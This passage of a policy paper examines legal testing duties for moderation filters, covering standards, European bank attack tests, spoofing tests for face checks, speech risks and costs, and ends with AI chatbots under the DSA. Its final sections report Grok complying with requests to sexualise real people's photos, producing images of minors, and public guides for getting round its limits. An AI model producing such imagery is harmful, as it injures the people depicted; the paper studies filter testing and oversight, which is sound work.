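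A company's promise binds only that company, so it can't protect a tester from prosecutors or from other people whose data the tester collects. The company can also withdraw the promise after an embarrassing result. A statute could offer firmer protection, but lawmakers would have to define a good-faith test, for instance by limiting how much data testers may keep and requiring them to report a weakness before publishing it. Even then, a safe harbour would only stop companies from punishing outsiders, and would not oblige them to provide a test copy, scores or past decisions. It would therefore help academics and campaign groups most with tests they can run from an ordinary account.

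## Which standards and models exist

A regulator that has chosen a tester and arranged access must still tell the tester what a proper test involves. It could cite a published standard instead of writing its own rules. Management standards require an organisation to have a process, testing standards describe how to measure something, and performance standards set a score that a product must reach. A regulator can already cite several management standards. The most relevant testing standards are unfinished, and none of the documents below sets a minimum score for a moderation filter under attack.

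### Management standards

In June 2025, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published standard 25389, *The safe framework* (ISO/IEC, 2025), which is free to download. It gives recommendations to organisations that offer a digital service to the public and have to manage risks from what users post and do. According to CyberPeace's *From Principles to Practice*, the text came from the Digital Trust & Safety Partnership, an association of technology companies. The partnership's own framework rates a company's practices on a five-step scale from "ad hoc" to "optimized". It covers moderation filters, but the scale measures how mature a process is, so a company could score well by reviewing its filter regularly and keeping good records, without ever trying to evade it.

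ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a management standard for any organisation that develops or uses AI. The European bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing standards to support the EU's AI Act. They have published one on quality management, EN 18286, but most of the rest are still in development, according to a list from Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site.

Like ISAE 3000, the accountants' standard behind most DSA audits, these standards can be met by a well-documented process that never includes an attack. They are still useful to a regulator that wants a company to name a responsible manager, schedule its tests and record what it did about the results.

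### Testing standards

There is no international standard on AI red teaming yet. ISO/IEC registered a project to write one, TS 42119-7, in April 2025. In August 2026 it was still an approved work item, an early stage, according to *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7*, the project page of the German standards body DIN. The planned text will apply to every type of AI system, including moderation filters, and will cover how to plan a red-teaming exercise, choose attacks and report the findings. Its scope does not mention a passing score.

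Two related documents are less useful here. TS 42119-2 (ISO/IEC, 2025) is an overview of AI testing that applies existing software-testing standards to AI. ISO/IEC also plan a part 8, which is meant to cover safety and red teaming for systems that answer written prompts with text, so it would suit chatbots better than moderation filters. According to the latest ISO/IEC status page, a working group has prepared a draft of part 8.

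Work on robustness is further along. ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023) describes how to prove mathematically that a neural network keeps a certain property, such as giving the same answer when the input changes within set limits. The method can produce a proof, a counterexample or no answer. It works best when engineers can define the permitted changes exactly, which is difficult when the change is a rewording of a post.

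ISO/IEC (2025) then circulated a draft of 24029-3, which uses statistics instead of proofs. Voting closed on 28 April 2026. One of its methods compares a network's performance under normal and difficult conditions. The network counts as robust if its performance drops by less than a set threshold. The draft doesn't specify a threshold, so testers must choose one in advance that suits the task and accepted good practice, and justify their choice.

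If the social network in the earlier example had used this method, set its limit at a drop of 40 percentage points and written down a plausible reason, its filter would count as robust, even though its recall fell 38 points under attack, from 95% to 57%. A much worse filter, whose recall fell from 30% to 25%, would look more robust because it dropped only 5 points. A regulator that cited this standard would therefore have to set the limit itself and add a minimum recall under attack.

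Another method in the draft counts how many test cases fail. For example, a tester might add a random web address to the end of many social media posts and check that the system's decisions don't change. The method resembles the functional tests in HateCheck. Like them, it uses a fixed list of changes, so it would probably overstate how well a filter resists someone who adapts to it.

The draft standard has only two sentences on measuring adversarial robustness. It suggests counting how often a network makes mistakes when someone changes the input by up to a fixed amount. This suits images, where a program can limit how much each pixel changes, but it is less suited to text, because someone can change every word of a post and keep its meaning. The best-known techniques the draft names also require access to the network's inner workings, which outside testers rarely have. The standard would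 also exclude older hash functions such as PhotoDNA, because it covers only neural networks.

Other parts of the draft would be useful in a testing duty. Companies would have to keep collecting data that represents how people use the system and retest on it, more often where the risk is higher. They should also recheck robustness after adapting a network to different hardware, because this can change its calculations. A regulator could apply the same check to a test copy running on different equipment from the live filter.

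The European draft standard on AI cybersecurity, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026), comes closest to describing an adversarial test. It has clauses on choosing relevant attacks, designing and running the tests, stating what the attacker knows, and red teaming. Its clause on acceptance criteria shares a page with four other headings, which leaves little room for scores suited to different systems. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, a company may use another measure and justify it in its documentation.

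CEN and CENELEC wrote the draft standard *prEN 18282* for systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk. Ordinary moderation filters are not on the Act's list, but companies can apply the standard to systems outside it. The catalogue entry gives January 2027 as the planned publication date. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) allows AI standards to skip the final vote if the earlier consultation goes well. When a standard skips the vote, the committee leaves the comments it received for the next edition, so the first edition may contain weaknesses that reviewers have already pointed out.

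Once published, the standard would gain legal force only if the European Commission found that it accurately reflects the AI Act and listed it in the EU's Official Journal, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. A company following the standard would then be presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. The Commission has asked for specifications on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity as separate subjects. A national regulator could copy the draft's test clauses into its own guidance sooner, but it would have to explain how they apply to posts.

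In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) offers voluntary guidance. Its *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) applies to all AI systems, including moderation filters, and lets each organisation decide how much risk to accept. A companion document on generative AI (2024) recommends regularly checking whether people can get round a system's safety measures. NIST has also published a classification of attacks on machine learning (2025), which gives testers a shared vocabulary for evasion. None of these documents sets a passing score. Guidance for advanced AI from government institutes in nine countries and the EU will probably not set one either. Their first joint document, completed in July 2026 according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), covers how to evaluate AI well rather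 than what score is good enough.

| Document | Kind | Status | Covers moderation filters? | Sets a threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 25389 | Management | Published | Yes | No |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Management | Published | Yes, if they use AI | No |
| EN 18286 | Management | Published | Written for the AI Act | No |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-7 | Testing | In preparation | Yes, if they use AI | None planned in its scope |
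| ISO/IEC 24029-3 | Testing | Draft | Only neural networks | Yes, but the user picks the number |
| prEN 18282 | Mainly testing | Draft | Only if a company chooses | Has acceptance criteria |
| NIST's AI framework | Management | Published | Yes, if they use AI | No |

There are almost no performance standards. Ofcom's accuracy standards set scores for a developer's evidence, not for its product's detection rate. A regulator has to look outside content moderation for a working example of an attack test.

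### Attack tests at European banks

In a threat-led penetration test, skilled testers imitate real criminal or state-backed groups and try to break into a bank. The European Union's *Advanced testing of ICT tools, systems and processes based on TLPT* (2022), Article 26 of the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), makes these tests compulsory for selected financial firms. The firms must run one at least every three years on the live systems that support their most important work. The authority can ask for more or fewer tests, depending on the firm's risk. According to *DORA*, guidance from Austria's financial regulator (the FMA), firms must also test critical systems by simpler means at least once a year, and test again after major changes or incidents.

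The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) lists who must take part, including the most systemically important banks, payment firms that handled more than €150 billion in each of the previous two years, and the largest stock exchanges and insurers. An authority can exempt a listed firm whose risk does not justify a test, or add a firm of another type. The regulation keeps the group small because the tests are complex and could crash a live system.

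Under DORA, banks choose and pay their testers, as platforms do with DSA auditors, but the rules on skill are much stricter. The DSA requires auditors to have technical competence but not experience of attacking systems. Under DORA, an outside team needs a manager with at least five years' experience of such testing and two other members with at least two years each. The firm must also supply five references from earlier jobs. The authority sees this evidence before the bank signs a contract and can block an unsuitable team. A bank that can't find a fully qualified team may hire a less experienced one if it takes steps to deal with the extra risk.

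The largest banks, which the European Central Bank supervises directly, can use only outside testers. Other firms may use their own staff if the authority agrees, but must bring in outsiders for every third test.

A typical test proceeds as follows:

1. The authority notifies the bank, which has six months to propose the functions to be tested. The authority must approve them.
2. An outside intelligence firm studies who might attack the bank and how. The bank picks at least three scenarios, and no more than one may rest on a hypothetical threat.
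3. The testers attack for at least 12 weeks. A small team inside the bank knows about the test, but the staff who defend its systems do not.
4. If the testers get stuck, that small team can give them information or access so that they can test the later stages too.
5. Afterwards the testers and defenders replay the attack together. The bank then writes a plan that gives the cause of each weakness, the proposed repair and who is responsible for it.

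The authority follows every stage and receives a summary of the findings with the repair plan. It then certifies that the bank ran the test properly, so that authorities in other countries can accept the result. There is no passing score, so a bank whose defences fail badly can still get the certificate. The public sees nothing, and the testers may not disclose results without permission.

This secrecy is meant to keep banks from picking easy scenarios, which they would have a reason to do if they expected a fine for every weakness. The regulation describes the test as a learning experience and encourages authorities not to let the officials who manage a test supervise the same bank during it. But the secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the authority accepted a weak test or whether the bank carried out its repairs.

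There is little evidence yet that the DORA tests have improved security. Many banks have probably not finished their first test, because the detailed rules took effect in July 2025 and allow about 60 weeks, not counting approvals: 26 to settle the scope, about four for intelligence, 12 for the attack, ten for the reports and replay, and eight for the summary and repair plan. The Bank of England has run a similar scheme, CBEST, since 2014 and publishes the weaknesses that testers commonly find. These findings show that the tests uncover real problems, but not that tested banks suffer fewer breaches afterwards. A fair comparison would be difficult because regulators choose the most important banks, which are also the most attractive targets.

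### Spoofing tests for faces and ages

Face recognition has a closer equivalent to an attack success rate. A spoofing attack, which the standards call a presentation attack, means showing the camera something false, such as a printed photograph, a video on a screen or a mask. ISO/IEC 30107-3 tells laboratories how to test whether a system notices. It defines two error rates:

- The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of spoofs that the system accepts as genuine.
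- The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine attempts that it wrongly treats as spoofs.

The laboratory calculates the first rate separately for each kind of spoof. If a system accepted 2 of 200 printed photographs, 4 of 200 videos and 15 of 50 masks, its error rates would be 1%, 2% and 30%. Pooling the attempts would give 21 of 450, or under 5%, and hide the high error rate for masks, even though a real attacker would choose a mask. Testers of a moderation filter could likewise report a separate attack success rate for each kind of alteration, because a single average depends on how many easy attempts the test includes.

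The standard sets no pass mark, so others have added their own. Google classes a face or fingerprint sensor on an Android phone as strong only if spoofs succeed no more than 7% of the time. Weaker sensors can still unlock a phone, but apps cannot rely on them for the most sensitive tasks. A regulator could likewise take the test method from a standard and set different limits for different uses. For example, it might still allow a filter with a high attack success rate to send posts to human reviewers, but require further safeguards before a service relies on the filter alone.

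Independent tests have shown why suppliers' own claims are not enough. In 2023 NIST published results on how well 82 programs from 45 developers detected nine kinds of spoof from ordinary images. Performance varied widely, and no program detected every kind well. NIST ran all the programs on the same unreleased images, so the developers could not tune their programs to the test. The same arrangement would largely address Ofcom's concern about cheating on a shared dataset.

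Age checks that estimate a person's age from their face raise the same problem, since a child may show the camera an adult's picture. Accuracy tests do not cover this. In 2024, for example, NIST compared six age estimation programs on millions of ordinary photographs and measured how far their estimates were from the true ages.

Australia's government commissioned a broader trial before it banned children under 16 from holding accounts on major social media services. The Age Check Certification Scheme, a British company, examined more than 60 technologies from 48 suppliers. In its final report, published in 2025, it concluded that age checks could work in Australia and that the systems were generally secure, but warned that no system was infallible because threats were changing quickly. This conclusion covers the suppliers as a group, so a regulator can't use it as a pass mark for individual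 products. Suppliers also chose whether to take part, and those with weak products had little reason to do so. The company sells certification to the same industry, which gives it expertise but also a commercial interest.

A check that does well in a trial may still fail in use. When Britain's age-check rules took effect in July 2025, users soon reported getting past at least one face-based check with images of a video game character. ISO/IEC 30107-3 does not cover attacks that feed false video into the software without using the camera, and CEN published a separate specification for those in 2024. A standard for filters would have the same problem, because any list of known evasion methods soon becomes incomplete.

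It is hard to show that public tests make these products more secure. In NIST's long-running tests of face recognition accuracy, the best programs failed to find the right person in 4% of searches in 2014 and 0.2% in 2018. But NIST attributed this improvement mainly to better neural networks, which developers would have adopted anyway. The tests showed buyers which products had improved, which may have put pressure on the other developers. Accuracy on ordinary photographs is also weak evidence of resistance to spoofing.

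### What carries over to filters

Much of DORA's procedure would suit moderation filters. A regulator could approve the testers and the threat model, keep the test date secret from the staff who run the filter, and require a repair plan with deadlines. DORA also allows several banks to share one test of a common technology supplier. Many websites rent the same moderation service, so they could share one test of the classifier, followed by a short check of each site's threshold.

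The three-year cycle would be too slow for a platform that may update its filter every week, whereas a bank's main systems change gradually. A DORA test also focuses on whether the attackers reach a few agreed targets, rather than how often they succeed. That suits an AI safety filter meant to block help with weapons, but tests of a filter for fraud or insults need to measure the attackers' success rate, and the spoofing standard is a better model for that.

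Testers in both fields can tell when a defence has failed, an advantage that most content moderation lacks. They know whether they reached the bank's payment system, or that the face they showed the camera was a mask. With hate speech or harassment, two careful reviewers may disagree about whether the original post broke the rule, and altering the post can make the question harder still. Part of the measured error rate will then reflect the reviewers' judgment, so a regulator that sets a fixed pass mark could punish a company for disagreeing with them.

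Detecting known child abuse images is much closer to the spoofing case. Somebody has already decided that the original is illegal, and testers can use harmless pictures as stand-ins. The two error rates also carry over directly, as the share of altered copies that the system misses and the share of unrelated pictures that it wrongly matches. Steinebach's tests of PhotoDNA already look much like this. Because his results varied so much between kinds of edit, a regulator could set a separate minimum for each kind, as long as it also defined how far testers may alter a picture before it no longer counts as a copy.

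## What a testing duty could do to lawful speech, smaller services and secrecy

A minimum score for matching known child abuse images would put little lawful speech at risk, because almost nobody has a lawful reason to post a picture that closely resembles one. But most filters screen material whose legality depends on context. If regulators score those filters on resistance to evasion, companies can raise their scores by blocking more posts, including lawful ones. A testing duty could also raise constitutional problems in the United States, reveal which evasion methods work, and cost small services more than they can afford.

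### Pressure to block lawful speech

Lowering a filter's threshold is usually cheaper than repairing it. On the invented social network, lowering the threshold blocked about 333 more lawful posts for each extra fraud it stopped. A score that counted only missed violations would still improve. The company would have little reason to avoid this, since its users bear most of the harm from over-blocking.

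Keller, in *Regulating platform risk and design*, argues more broadly that lawmakers often use vague duties about "systems" or "risk mitigation" to make platforms remove speech that the law could not ban directly. To see how a company might read such duties, she asked a version of ChatGPT customised for safety regulation how to comply with the DSA. The advice it produced was to act against "harmful" as well as illegal content and to monitor posts proactively, although EU law forbids governments to impose general monitoring. A chatbot is not a legal authority, but Keller argues that compliance staff could plausibly reach the same answers from the same vague texts. She accepts that a law can usefully regulate moderation systems, for example by giving users a way to appeal against wrongful removals. A testing duty could be useful in the same way or open to her objection, depending on what a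 company must do about a bad result.

A challenge to a Texas law shows how hard it is to prove in advance that a duty on platforms will suppress lawful speech. The law required platforms to keep known minors from seeing content that promotes, glorifies or facilitates self-harm, eating disorders or substance abuse, among other things. A YouTube executive stated that the company could avoid large penalties only by withholding from them everything that mentions self-harm. A man who posts about living with bipolar disorder feared that platforms would filter his advice, and an advertising agency feared for its campaign on the warning signs of sex trafficking. Writing for a federal appeals court in *Computer & Communications Industry Association v. Paxton*, Douglas (2026) found these predictions too speculative to give the speakers standing to sue. The executive had described only what YouTube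 "may" do, and the company had an interest in defeating the law.

The evidence is better on whose posts filters wrongly block. The tests described earlier showed a bias against posts that mention gay and transgender people or quote hate to condemn it. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) found that classifiers trained on widely used datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. If companies respond to a test by lowering their thresholds for blocking, the groups that hate speech rules are meant to protect could lose many lawful posts.

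A test can discourage overblocking by scoring lawful control posts alongside the violating ones and limiting how many a filter may block. Testers should report results separately for the kinds of speech that filters are known to misjudge, with enough posts of each kind to measure the rate, because a low overall rate can hide a high rate for one kind. Suppose 100 of 5,000 control posts are by people discussing their own sexuality, and a filter blocks 20 of those and 78 of the others. It has blocked just under 2% of all the control posts but 20% of the posts in that group.

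Lawmakers could also limit the duty to clearly illegal material. *Online Safety Regulations Around The World* (Olaizola Rosenblat, Agrawal and Yap, 2025) compared 26 regulations in 19 jurisdictions and recommended this limit for removal duties in general. It found that seven jurisdictions require proactive measures against content that is lawful but harmful or undesirable. It argues that duties to take unspecified proactive measures encourage platforms to remove more than necessary, because that is the safest way to avoid liability.

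Using control posts and limiting the test to illegal material would together largely remove the incentive to over-block, provided that a company faces the same consequences for blocking too much as for missing too much. However, the test would then leave out lawful abuse and much self-harm content, where people also use coded language to evade filters. Some illegal material is also hard to recognise without context, because a threat and a quotation of the same threat can contain identical words.

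Neither measure prevents officials from informally pressuring a company. In 2024 Thierry Breton, then a European commissioner, wrote to X demanding that it mitigate risks from its interview with Donald Trump. Others at the Commission publicly criticised the letter, and Keller writes that conduct like Breton's deeply shook her belief that the DSA is only about systems. An official with a platform's test scores would have another way to pressure it. Olaizola Rosenblat and colleagues recommend giving enforcement to an independent agency with limited powers. For a testing duty, those limits could include a ban on telling a company which lawful posts to remove or where to set its threshold.

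### The First Amendment

The First Amendment to the US Constitution restricts the government's power to make companies speak as well as its power to silence them. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, explain the three tests that courts use for compulsory disclosures:

- **Strict scrutiny** is the default. The government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws survive.
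- **Intermediate scrutiny** applies to commercial speech, such as advertising. The law must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary.
- **Zauderer review**, named after a 1985 Supreme Court case, applies to purely factual and uncontroversial information about a company's own goods or services. The disclosure must be reasonably related to the government's aim and not unduly burdensome. Most laws survive.

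A platform challenging a testing duty would argue for strict scrutiny. Its best precedent would be *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. The state had required social media companies to report twice a year on whether and how their terms defined six categories of content, including hate speech, disinformation and harassment, and what they did about each. The court held that these reports probably compelled companies to reveal their opinions on contested political subjects. It applied strict scrutiny and found the provisions would probably fail. In 2025 the parties agreed to a judgment that permanently blocked them.

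The blocked provisions also covered statistics, such as how many posts a company had flagged in each category and how often it reversed a decision on appeal. A law requiring platforms to publish their filters' recall for "hate speech" or "disinformation" would therefore be at serious risk of being blocked in that court, even though recall is a measurement. But the judges left open whether California could require companies to describe how automated systems enforce the companies' own terms and when a person reviews the decision.

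Courts in New York have been more receptive to disclosure laws. The Congressional Research Service's *First Amendment Challenges to Regulation of Social Media* (2026) describes *Volokh v. James*, a challenge to a state law about policies on hateful conduct. In 2025 a federal appeals court reasoned that the existence of a company's moderation policy is an uncontroversial fact, even if the policy itself is controversial. It would uphold a disclosure law that left companies free to choose their policies, but not one that made them adopt the state's definition of hateful conduct. In June 2026 New York's highest court ruled that the law did not require platforms to refer to that definition.

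In August 2026 a US judge also dismissed X's challenge to a different New York law, Reuters reported in *Judge dismisses lawsuit by Elon Musk’s X challenging New York hate speech law* (2026). Under that law, companies must reveal how they monitor five kinds of content: disinformation, harassment, extremism, hate speech and political interference from abroad. All five were also on California's list. Courts in California and New York could therefore rule differently on a testing law until the Supreme Court settles the question.

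The next important ruling may come from *xAI v. Bonta*, which concerns a California law requiring AI developers to publish summaries of their training data. In March 2026 a trial judge refused to block the law. He treated the summaries as commercial speech but applied intermediate scrutiny, and warned that xAI might still win as the case developed. The appeal is pending. Civil liberties groups have taken different positions on compulsory transparency laws. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) defends the training data law, while EFF (2024), a digital rights group, opposed California's mandatory moderation reports because it considered moderation particularly vulnerable to chilling effects from government involvement.

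None of these cases concerned a duty to let somebody test a filter. Such a duty mainly requires conduct, since the company would provide a test copy and the tester would submit posts. The company wouldn't have to say what it thinks hate speech is. A finding that 380 of 950 altered posts got through is also closer to a fact about a product than to an opinion about content. A Ninth Circuit ruling on climate reports would fit this distinction. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*, California may make companies report emissions from their own operations, but for now may not make them report indirect emissions or climate-related financial risk.

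A test still needs a definition of failure, and that definition could reflect the state's opinions. If the state decides which posts are hateful and then measures how many a platform lets through, the platform can argue that the state is judging its editorial choices by the state's own standard. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that a platform's choices about which views to convey are expressive. xAI and the US Justice Department make a related argument against Colorado's law on AI discrimination. They say it forces developers to embed "state-enforced orthodoxy", according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction*. Governor Jared Polis has proposed removing the law's bias audits.

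Testers could avoid much of this problem by applying the platform's own rules to lawful content and using legal definitions only for material that the First Amendment does not protect, such as child abuse images and fraud. An agreed test method would also help, because some Ninth Circuit judges have treated scientific disagreement as enough to make a disclosure "controversial", and a company could point to the conflicting results for Perspective.

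The regulator could also publish the results itself, so the company would not have to say anything. A Colorado judge blocked compulsory social media warnings for minors partly because the state could have given minors the information itself. A yearly test should also be a lighter burden than Florida's rule that platforms explain each removal in detail. A federal appeals court thought that rule probably unconstitutional because platforms remove millions of posts a day, although the Supreme Court later set the judgment aside for other reasons.

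State legislatures face a further obstacle in Section 230, a federal law that protects platforms from being treated as the publisher of what their users post. The Texas law is a rare American precedent for a duty to test filters, because it required people to check that the filters worked. Douglas and her colleagues held in July 2026 that Section 230 overrides the law's monitoring and filtering requirement. They asked whether a duty would necessarily make a company monitor, alter or remove what other people post. A company could test a separate copy of its filter on invented posts without doing any of that, but it would almost certainly have to do so to meet a duty to catch 80% of real violations. Congress could remove this obstacle by changing Section 230, but the First Amendment would still apply.

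### Published results and evaders

Publishing how testers got past a filter also shows other people how to do it. The risk is greatest when the method requires few resources and works on many services, and the flaw takes months to fix. But secrecy offers limited protection, because evaders also learn by trial and error. The traders on AliExpress discovered without a published audit that listing a product under a false category brought weaker checks.

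| Option | What the public sees | What evaders gain | Who can check the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full publication | Scores, methods and examples | Working methods, until the company repairs the filter | Anyone |
| Delayed summary | Scores first, kinds of weakness after repair | Little, if the repair works | Outsiders, in part |
| Confidential report | At most, that a test took place | Nothing, unless the report leaks | The regulator |

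Publishing test results in full puts the most pressure on a company and lets other researchers repeat the work. Microsoft's update to PhotoDNA suggests that an operator can fix simple weaknesses like those researchers publish. But a platform that rents its filter may have to wait for the vendor, and some weaknesses have no quick fix. A confidential scheme like the one for European banks gives evaders no help, but the public has to trust that the regulator set a hard test and insisted on fixes.

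Delayed summaries are the best compromise for most filters. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws, normally gives software makers 90 days to repair a flaw before it publishes the details. A regulator could likewise wait to describe each kind of weakness until a repeat test shows that the repair works. It could publish the test plan, the overall attack success rate and the share of lawful posts blocked immediately. It should hold back detailed breakdowns for longer. If a filter caught 75% of disguised posts in German but 30% in Estonian, fraudsters who saw both figures would know to use Estonian.

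The DSA's rule on redaction already allows something similar. Article 42(5) lets a service redact anything it considers might expose security weaknesses, reveal confidential information, undermine public security or harm users. The service must give regulators its reasons for each redaction. But it makes the first decision itself, and "might" is an easy standard to meet, so it could redact an embarrassing score along with the method that produced it.

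A testing law could prevent this by listing the figures that a service may never remove, such as the overall scores and the number of unrepaired weaknesses, and by requiring a specific reason for any other removal. The trial judge in the xAI case required similar specificity about trade secrets. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* explains that xAI's objection failed at that stage because the company had not identified its secrets precisely enough to separate them from general knowledge in the field.

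### Costs for small services

Public figures for the cost of testing a moderation filter adversarially are hard to find, but labour gives a rough estimate. The earlier example needed about 380 hours of attacks for one kind of content in one language. At an assumed €100 an hour, that is €38,000, excluding the cost of reviewing the results. The cost depends on the number of test posts and hardly at all on the size of the service, so it would be 0.04% of revenue for a platform that earns €100 million a year and 19% for a forum that earns €200,000. Some small services would probably close their comment sections rather than pay for testing.

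Lawmakers usually respond by exempting smaller services. The DSA's audits apply only to very large services, and the Texas law exempted small businesses. The New York law that X challenged covers companies with at least $100 million in annual revenue, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Judge rejects Musk's X lawsuit over New York hate speech law*. But a revenue threshold can exempt a popular site that earns little, and people evading filters can move to untested services. Olaizola Rosenblat and colleagues therefore favour laws that cover many services but vary the duties by size, type and risk. For example, a small site that lets strangers send pictures to children might need testing more than a large site that sells furniture.

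Many small services don't build their own filters, so testing each service would mean attacking the same few products repeatedly. Suppose 200 sites rent one filter. Testing each site separately would cost €7.6 million at the rate above. A single test of the vendor's product, twice as thorough, would cost €76,000. Adding a short check of each site at €1,000 would bring the total to €276,000, or €1,380 per site. Only the vendor can repair the classifier, and one repair would protect every customer.

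The short checks are necessary because each site has its own settings. A site might have switched off a category, failed to install an update or never connected the filter to private messages. Sending a few hundred known test items through the live service would reveal such mistakes and wouldn't require an expert.

The EU would need a new rule to require testing of vendors' filters, because the DSA's audit duty falls on very large services rather than on the companies that sell filters. A vendor that offers a filter for free might withdraw it rather than pay for tests. If the filter is a model that anyone can download, the vendor can't update the copies already in use. Telling 200 customers about an unrepaired weakness is almost the same as publishing it, so they should receive only the score and advice on safe settings at first, and the details after the repair.

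### Test and repair, or a pass mark

A pass mark is easy to explain and enforce because the company knows its target and the public can see whether the company met it. But the test is less precise than a single number makes it look. If the law required 60% recall under attack, the social network would fail with 57%, although sampling error alone is about three points either way. A more skilled team might have pushed the same filter down to 45%, and a less skilled one might have passed it. Companies would therefore have a strong reason to look for weak testers.

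Under a duty to test and repair, a company would have to give competent testers access, meet a deadline for fixing the weaknesses they found, and pass a repeat test with new variations, all without blocking more lawful posts than before. It would face a fine for hiding a weakness or failing to act on it, but not for having one. The company would therefore have less reason to steer testers towards easy cases. The duty also makes sense even when nobody can agree on a fair minimum score.

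A poor filter could stay poor, because a company could repair ten narrow weaknesses every year and still miss most disguised posts. Some weaknesses also can't be repaired without restricting lawful speech, because the disguised posts look just like innocent ones. In that case the company should be able to use another measure, such as human review or limits on new accounts, if it explains its choice. The DSA similarly lets a service reject an auditor's recommendation if it gives reasons and an alternative. The regulator should compare the scores from year to year and step in if they don't improve.

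A duty to test and repair filters also has legal advantages over a minimum recall. A minimum recall for everything on a platform would in practice force it to scan every post, which is hard to reconcile with the EU's ban on general monitoring. A repair duty could be limited to filters a service already uses, though the service might then drop a filter to escape the duty unless another law required it to control the same risk. In the United States, a state law that ordered repairs could still conflict with Section 230, so the safest state law would require only the test and let the regulator publish the result.

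A pass mark makes most sense for filters that match known child abuse images, because the illegality of the originals is not in dispute. A strict limit on false matches would stop a service from passing simply by loosening its match settings. For fraud, threats and hate speech, a duty to test filters and fix the failures found is better than a pass mark.

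## What platform oversight teaches about auditing AI safety filters

A duty to test filters and repair the failures could apply to chatbots as well as social networks, and the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) now covers both. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated OpenAI's ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the DSA. ChatGPT is the first generative AI service in the Act's strictest tier, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. It will therefore soon undergo the kind of yearly audit that has so far produced almost no adversarial tests of moderation filters.

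### ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act

The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* gives OpenAI until January 2027 to comply with the Act. OpenAI must then assess ChatGPT's risks and be audited every year, and researchers will have a right to data. The risks it must assess include the spread of illegal content and harm to minors, users' mental well-being, elections and public security. The first platforms' duties began in August 2023, and their audits appeared in late 2024. On the same timetable, the first audit of ChatGPT would appear around spring 2028.

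It is not yet clear how much of ChatGPT the audit will cover. The designation is based on the 159.1 million monthly EU users of its search function. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that these are only some of ChatGPT's users, because many conversations don't involve a web search. But Article 34 also requires a service to assess "related systems", and they see a case for treating the chat function as one.

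Under the narrow view, OpenAI and its auditor could examine how ChatGPT chooses and cites web pages but leave out how it answers a question about self-harm from its training. That would be a strange way to test a safety filter, since a user can ask the same question with or without a search. The audit regulation's recital on large language models favours the broader view, because it says auditors should test the chat functions themselves.

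### How Grok's safeguards failed

X had already faced the same question of scope with Grok, a chatbot that its sister company xAI built into the platform. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could ask Grok to alter photographs of real people to show them undressed or in sexual poses. Bloomberg's *Grok Sexual Images Draw Rebuke, France Flags Content as Illegal* (2026) reported on 2 January that Grok had published images of minors in minimal clothing, apparently against its own usage policy. Bloomberg's *Grok’s Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026) reported that, at the peak that month, people used Grok thousands of times an hour to digitally undress others without their consent.

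*Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) puts the number of child abuse images Grok produced in 11 days at 23,000 or more. The figure comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X once sued. The group found 101 sexualised images that appeared to show children in a random sample of 20,000 Grok images, and scaled up to Grok's total output over the period. Sampling error alone is about 20% either way, and some of the images may not meet the legal definition of child abuse material. But even a much lower figure would mean the safeguards had failed on a large scale.

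In mid-January X told Ofcom (2026) that it had taken measures to stop people using Grok's account on X to create intimate images. Nine Reuters reporters then tested Grok, as reported in the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*. They submitted photographs of themselves and one another in clothes and asked for sexualised or humiliating versions, often adding that the person had not agreed. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in the first round and 29 of 43 in the second, about two weeks later. ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama refused the same or nearly the same requests every time, so refusing them was already technically possible.

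The fall from 82% to 67% could be chance, given so few requests, and X did not say whether it had changed anything between the two rounds. The reporters also found that Grok's public account on X was producing fewer such images, while the separate chatbot still produced them. X had restricted the public account more tightly than the chatbot, so a tester who tried only the account would have concluded that the repair worked.

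The reporters stated the forbidden purpose openly and did not try to evade the safeguard, which should have made refusal easier. Their test was closer to an accuracy test than an adversarial one, and it found a basic failure without any attack. They used their own pictures and did not ask for nudity or explicit sex, so they could test the safeguard without creating illegal material. Because of that caution, their results don't show how Grok would have handled the worst requests.

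In June, Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) described a Wired investigation that found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's own website. Guides to getting round the January limits were also circulating publicly. The images may predate those limits, so the finding is better evidence of how Grok's website moderates what it hosts than of how well its image generator refuses new requests.

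### Two investigations without a finding

Ofcom opened an investigation into X on 12 January 2026, and the European Commission followed on 26 January. The Commission is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of building Grok into its platform, and whether X sent it the special risk assessment that the Digital Services Act requires before a launch of this kind (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

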